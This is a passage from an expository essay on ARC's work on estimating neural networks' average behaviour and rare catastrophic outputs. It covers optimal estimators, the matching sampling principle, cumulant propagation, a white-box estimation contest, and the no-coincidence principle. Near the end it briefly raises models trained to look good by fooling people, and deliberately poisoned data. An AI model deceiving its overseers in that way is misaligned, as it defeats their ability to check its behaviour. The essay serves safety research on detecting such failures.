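Eight years earlier, *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy and Appel, 2016) had also defined good estimates by their average error over a distribution, but without a fixed list of predictors. The paper begins with a bet on whether 7614829, the number on a passing car's licence plate, is prime. About 6% of numbers that size are prime, and checking that this one isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5 raises the probability to a little over 20%. The number is 271 × 28,099, but nobody could be expected to work that out as the car went by.

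Kosoy and Appel call a polynomial-time estimator optimal if no other polynomial-time estimator has a mean squared error that is lower by more than a margin that becomes negligible as the problems or the available computing time grow. Their orthogonality theorem shows that if we multiply an optimal estimator's error by the output of any polynomial-time algorithm, including the estimator itself, the product averages close to zero. If the margin in squared error is ε, this average is guaranteed only to be within about √ε of zero. The converse also holds, with a stronger bound.

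They also prove that any two optimal estimators for the same problem nearly agree on average. Under the criteria of linearity and respect for proofs, by contrast, estimates could depend on which solution a solver found.

Kosoy and Appel give two general existence results. One covers every problem of this type but relies on "advice", extra information that the estimator is given and doesn't have to compute. The advice is the best program below a certain length and running time. Finding that program could take an enormous amount of computation, and for some problems no algorithm can find it.

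The other result needs no advice if an efficient algorithm can generate random problems together with answers that are right on average. The estimator generates a batch of these examples, runs every program up to a certain length on them, and applies the one with the smallest squared error to the given problem. The length limit grows only logarithmically, so the search takes polynomial time, but it would still be far too slow in practice. For some problems, Kosoy and Appel show that no optimal estimator exists without advice.

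None of this refutes the 2024 conjectures, which concern exact accuracy for sums that can be arbitrarily large. The theorems apply to quantities with a fixed bound and allow errors that vanish only in the limit.

Kosoy and Appel's estimators also depend on a distribution, though somewhat less rigidly. An optimal estimator remains optimal if an efficient rule gives some problems more weight, but the permitted margin grows in proportion to how rare those problems are. If they were as rare as non-negative matrices are among 10 × 10 matrices, the margin would be 2¹⁰⁰ times as large.

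The main difference from ARC's problem is that these estimators take no arguments as input. They select a program because it did well on examples, much as a logical inductor relies on a good track record, so their optimality doesn't show what a particular argument implies about a particular Y. ARC's later standard also compares an estimator with a competing method, but that method is just random sampling.

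## Is doing at least as well as random sampling a better standard?

Random sampling is the usual way to estimate a neural network's average behaviour. It involves running the network on many randomly chosen inputs and averaging the results. ARC wants estimators that also work for failures too rare to appear in any sample of practical size.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the intended use. A second program, the catastrophe detector, labels each of a model's outputs 1 if catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the model to lower the average label, while another process searches for kinds of input that raise it. Both need a good estimate of that average. Suppose the detector outputs 1 only when three conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is about 10⁻¹⁸.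 Estimating this directly would take roughly 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take only about three million.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton worked on the same problem in a 2024 paper on language models. They compared several ways to estimate the probability of a rare output and checked the estimates against brute-force sampling.

### The matching sampling principle

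The average of N random samples has an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. With a variance of 1 and 10,000 samples, the expected squared error is 0.0001, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.01. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a "mechanistic" estimator can always do at least as well in about the same computing time.

More exactly, for every architecture (the general design of a network or other program) there should be an estimator G. For every setting θ of the architecture's parameters there should be an explanation π, at most about as long as θ, such that for every error tolerance ε:

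- G takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
- G's squared error, averaged over a random "context" c, is at most ε² times the average variance of the output. This is the error that 1/ε² random samples would give.
- G is mechanistic.

The context c is an extra input, included because π could otherwise contain the network's average output and G could simply copy it. G must estimate the average for a randomly chosen c, and π is generally too short to list the answers for every c.

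ARC asks only that an estimator match random sampling because some behaviour has no structure to exploit. Suppose a program's output depends on only ten input bits, and its values on the 1,024 possible settings are like coin tosses. An estimator with time to check 512 settings can assume that half of the others give 1. Its expected squared error is then 1/8,192, a quarter of the 1/2,048 expected from 512 random samples. This gain is much smaller than the one in the example of the three conditions.

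The principle again measures accuracy by closeness to the true value, which was no use for judging a single estimate. But here the estimator's average error over many instances must be no larger than that of random sampling, and its computing time is limited.

### What "mechanistic" means

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. A 2026 overview of ARC's research, written by a staff member as a personal view, illustrates the rule with the Liouville function. This function equals +1 for integers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. The problem is to estimate its average over the integers from 1 to 2³⁰ (about a billion).

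Suppose we calculate 1,000 values and get 520 results of +1 and 480 of −1, which add up to 40. Sampling divides this sum by 1,000 and estimates the average as 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts with an estimate of 0 for every value, because there is no reason to expect more of one sign than the other. Each calculated value replaces only its own 0, so the estimated average over all 2³⁰ values is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

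In this case the mechanistic estimate is probably much closer to the truth. If the values behave like unrelated coin tosses, the true average is typically within about 0.00003 of zero, so the 0.04 is almost entirely noise. The estimator may even choose at random which values to calculate, as long as it doesn't treat them as representative.

The same rule can produce estimates that seem unreasonable. Suppose a program has n input bits, a crude argument suggests that its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs that we check. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, while the mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ. Even if the program always outputs 1, the mechanistic estimator can return 1 only when π includes an explanation of why it does.

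### Cumulant propagation

ARC's most developed result concerns multilayer perceptrons with random weights. In a multilayer perceptron, each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies an activation function to each sum. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with 0. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of one particular network from its weights, when the inputs are independent standard normal variables.

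Their method, cumulant propagation, never runs the network on an input. It works out how the numbers in each layer vary over all possible inputs, and summarises this in quantities called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. The basic algorithm has four steps:

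1. Choose the highest order K to track, and write down the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has average 0 and variance 1, and all the other cumulants are 0.
2. At each set of weighted sums, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones. Exact formulas exist for this. For instance, the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages.
3. At each activation function, expand the function as a series of polynomials suited to normal distributions (Hermite polynomials). Use the first few terms to estimate the cumulants of the function's outputs.
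4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every layer, and return the averages at the output.

In these networks, a first-layer sum typically has average 0 and variance 2. After ReLU, the average is about 0.56 and the variance about 0.68. The averages in the next layer are weighted sums of these post-ReLU averages.

Leaving out the later terms in step 3 adds little error to the covariance of two different neurons, which is only about 1/√n in a network with n neurons per layer. But a neuron's own variance doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, and neither does the error from leaving out terms. Wu and colleagues therefore separately treat cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once, by expanding powers of the activation function. When K is odd, they also track one total from the next order up. Without these two corrections, the error stopped falling as width increased.

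With the corrections, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, a version with more compact storage achieves a squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², provided ε² is at most of order 1/n². Sampling takes time of order n²/ε², which is n times as long.

The experiments used ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide and treated the average of about 17 billion samples as the true value. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they began to do worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms, which nobody had seriously optimised for hardware, often lose to sampling in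 running time.

Wu and colleagues also tested the algorithm on rare events. They replaced the last activation function with a threshold, so the algorithm had to estimate the probability that a number exceeds 3. It used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples require, and its relative error was below 30% for probabilities of around two in a million. That many samples would contain no such event about 99% of the time.

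### Products of random factors

*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that a similar method works for averages of products. Its examples include the number of solutions of a random 3-SAT formula and the permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones. Both are #P-hard to compute exactly in general, but the estimator is allowed errors as large as those of sampling, and only its average performance on random instances counts.

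In the simplest example, the problem is to find the fraction of directions in n-dimensional space that lie on the chosen side of each of k random planes through the origin. Each plane gives a function that equals 1 on the chosen side and 0 on the other, so the answer is the average of the product of these k functions. The algorithm starts with the constant 1 and multiplies in one function at a time. After each multiplication, it replaces the result with the best-fitting polynomial of low degree. It then calculates the final polynomial's average exactly.

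The permitted degree d is the largest for which nᵈ is no more than the number of samples to match. With 100 dimensions and 10,000 samples, the polynomials are quadratic. Finding the best fit by ordinary regression would take time proportional to the square of the number of samples, which is too slow. ARC found a faster method that also uses Hermite polynomials.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

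In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests, invited others to improve on cumulant propagation. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to use no sampling.

Each entry receives the weights of random ReLU networks and estimates the average value of every neuron in the last layer. AIcrowd multiplies the mean squared error for each network by the fraction of the computing budget that the entry used or by 0.5, whichever is larger. (AIcrowd's *Problem Setup* gives this minimum as 0.1.) An error of 10⁻⁶ with 80% of the budget scores 8 × 10⁻⁷, and lower scores are better. If an entry exceeds the budget, the grader replaces its estimates with zeros.

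The networks in Phase 1 were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, contestant skye_nygaard (2026) reported a score of 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ on the 50 public networks, compared with 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ for ordinary sampling. That entry used the same carefully spaced set of inputs for every network, whatever its weights.

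For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. The Phase 1 outcome counts against ARC's expectation for networks that are deep relative to their width, on which its own algorithm was already weak. It doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which is only the claim that a suitable estimator exists.

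### Can a score replace the word "mechanistic"?

A contest score doesn't show whether a method is mechanistic or just chooses its samples cleverly, so ARC offers a separate prize for the best algorithmic idea. The *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour mechanistic methods and leave the decision to ARC's discretion. Applying the principle requires the same kind of judgement, because random sampling meets the first two conditions and is ruled out only by the third, which has no definition.

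In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report an attempt to find a formal substitute. They had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than sampling, meaning that its "cumulative squared error" is finite. For sampling, the squared errors at successive sample sizes are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum is infinite. If the conjecture were true, researchers could perhaps find mechanistic estimators by searching for ones with a finite total, a task well suited to AI systems.

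They found such estimators for several problems, including random logic formulas. But an internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample to the general conjecture, which the group verified in Lean, a computer proof checker. Even without the counterexample, a finite total would not have been a reliable sign that an estimator is mechanistic, because non-mechanistic quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their sample points evenly, often achieve one. Hilton and colleagues say the counterexample doesn't disprove the matching sampling principle, though it makes them slightly less confident in it. They also have less hope of finding a simple formal proxy for the principle.

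### When beating sampling means little

Squared error is also a poor measure for the rare failures that ARC most wants to estimate. If an event has a probability of one in a million, an estimator that always returns 0 has a squared error of 10⁻¹², which is a hundredth of the expected squared error from using 10,000 random samples.

| Number of samples | Expected squared error of sampling | Squared error of always guessing 0 |
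|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹² |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² |
| 100 million | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹² |

The principle as a whole does exclude the constant 0, because it requires an estimator to match sampling at every tolerance, and sampling becomes more accurate than a guess of 0 after a million samples. But for a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, that takes around 10¹⁸ samples, which nobody will ever run. At any feasible number of samples, an estimator could be wrong about such a probability by a factor of a million and still beat sampling. Relative error is more informative here, since a guess of 0 is always off by 100%. Wu and colleagues used relative error in their test of rare events.

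ARC hopes that an estimator that does at least as well as sampling in every case will do far better in cases with a lot of structure, such as trained networks. The example with three independent conditions shows how that could happen, but the principle doesn't guarantee it.

### Trained networks

The results so far are averages over random weights, so they depend on a chosen distribution, as accuracy did. Training moves a network away from that distribution. Cumulant propagation works because high-order cumulants matter little in wide random networks, but a few of them may matter a lot in a trained network.

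ARC replies that π can supply the missing structure as advice, for example by specifying which cumulants to track. In the version of the principle ARC calls "train and explain", a second algorithm uses the training process to build π as training proceeds, and takes about as long as the training itself. Recovering the structure from the finished weights might be impossible. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be rewritten so that its code reveals nothing beyond its input-output behaviour, and a network's weights might conceal its workings in the same way.

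The reply assumes that there is always structure to find, which ARC calls the no-coincidence principle. Under this principle, if something happens that would be extremely unlikely according to a simple heuristic argument, there must be a structural reason for it. The overview's example is a random reversible circuit, which shuffles the possible strings of N bits. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, the chance that it leaves every string in place is 1/(2ᴺ)!. That is 1 in 40,320 for three bits and about 1 in 10³⁵ for five. If a large circuit leaves every string in place, one would look for a reason, such as the circuit's second half undoing its first.

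ARC applies this idea to a circuit with 100 input bits that should output 1 half the time but does so only 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference, which is far too large to be chance across all 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. One possible reason is that several parts of the circuit use the same inputs. For example, a naive calculation gives (x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃) a 1/16 probability of being true because it counts x₂ twice. The correct probability is 1/8, and π would only have to include the fact that x₂ is repeated.

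But selection can produce a surprising result without any such structure. If a training process tries a huge number of random networks and keeps the one with the most extreme average, that average comes from luck and search. ARC would let π include the claim that the network is an unlucky one, even though G can't check this. If advice had to be checkable, G would need more time, by a factor of the number of parameters, and ARC doubts that this would be feasible. Allowing claims that G can't check makes it harder to say how an explanation differs from a hint about the answer.

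There is little evidence yet that the advice can be found. According to ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), the largest trained model that ARC's researchers more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, and they had tried and failed to understand one with 432. The staff member who wrote the overview of ARC's research says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial case of plugging structure into an estimator, and that continued failure would be a "huge red flag".

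### Facts that come from the data

Even a perfect account of a network's internal structure would leave out part of what determines its behaviour. A language model learns that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but no reasoning about its weights could establish how often people write this. An estimator has to learn such facts from samples, and it is then unclear which regularities in the data it should accept without explanation. "The model behaves well when asked to" is also a regularity, and an estimator that accepts it without explanation has assumed what it was supposed to check. The problem is worse when a model uses the internet or delegates work to other AI systems, because the reasons for its success then lie partly outside it.

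ARC proposes using samples to learn about the data, and mechanistic reasoning to work out what the model does with it. The overview justifies this by arguing that training has optimised the model to look good to people, perhaps by fooling them, while nobody has optimised the natural world in this way. It makes an exception for data that someone has deliberately poisoned.

The division is clear in simple cases. If the inputs come from a normal distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean, one can estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the model's average output mechanistically. For inputs like the questions people ask a chatbot, ARC would need a workable description of the possible input distributions. According to the overview, ARC has spent very little time on such problems.
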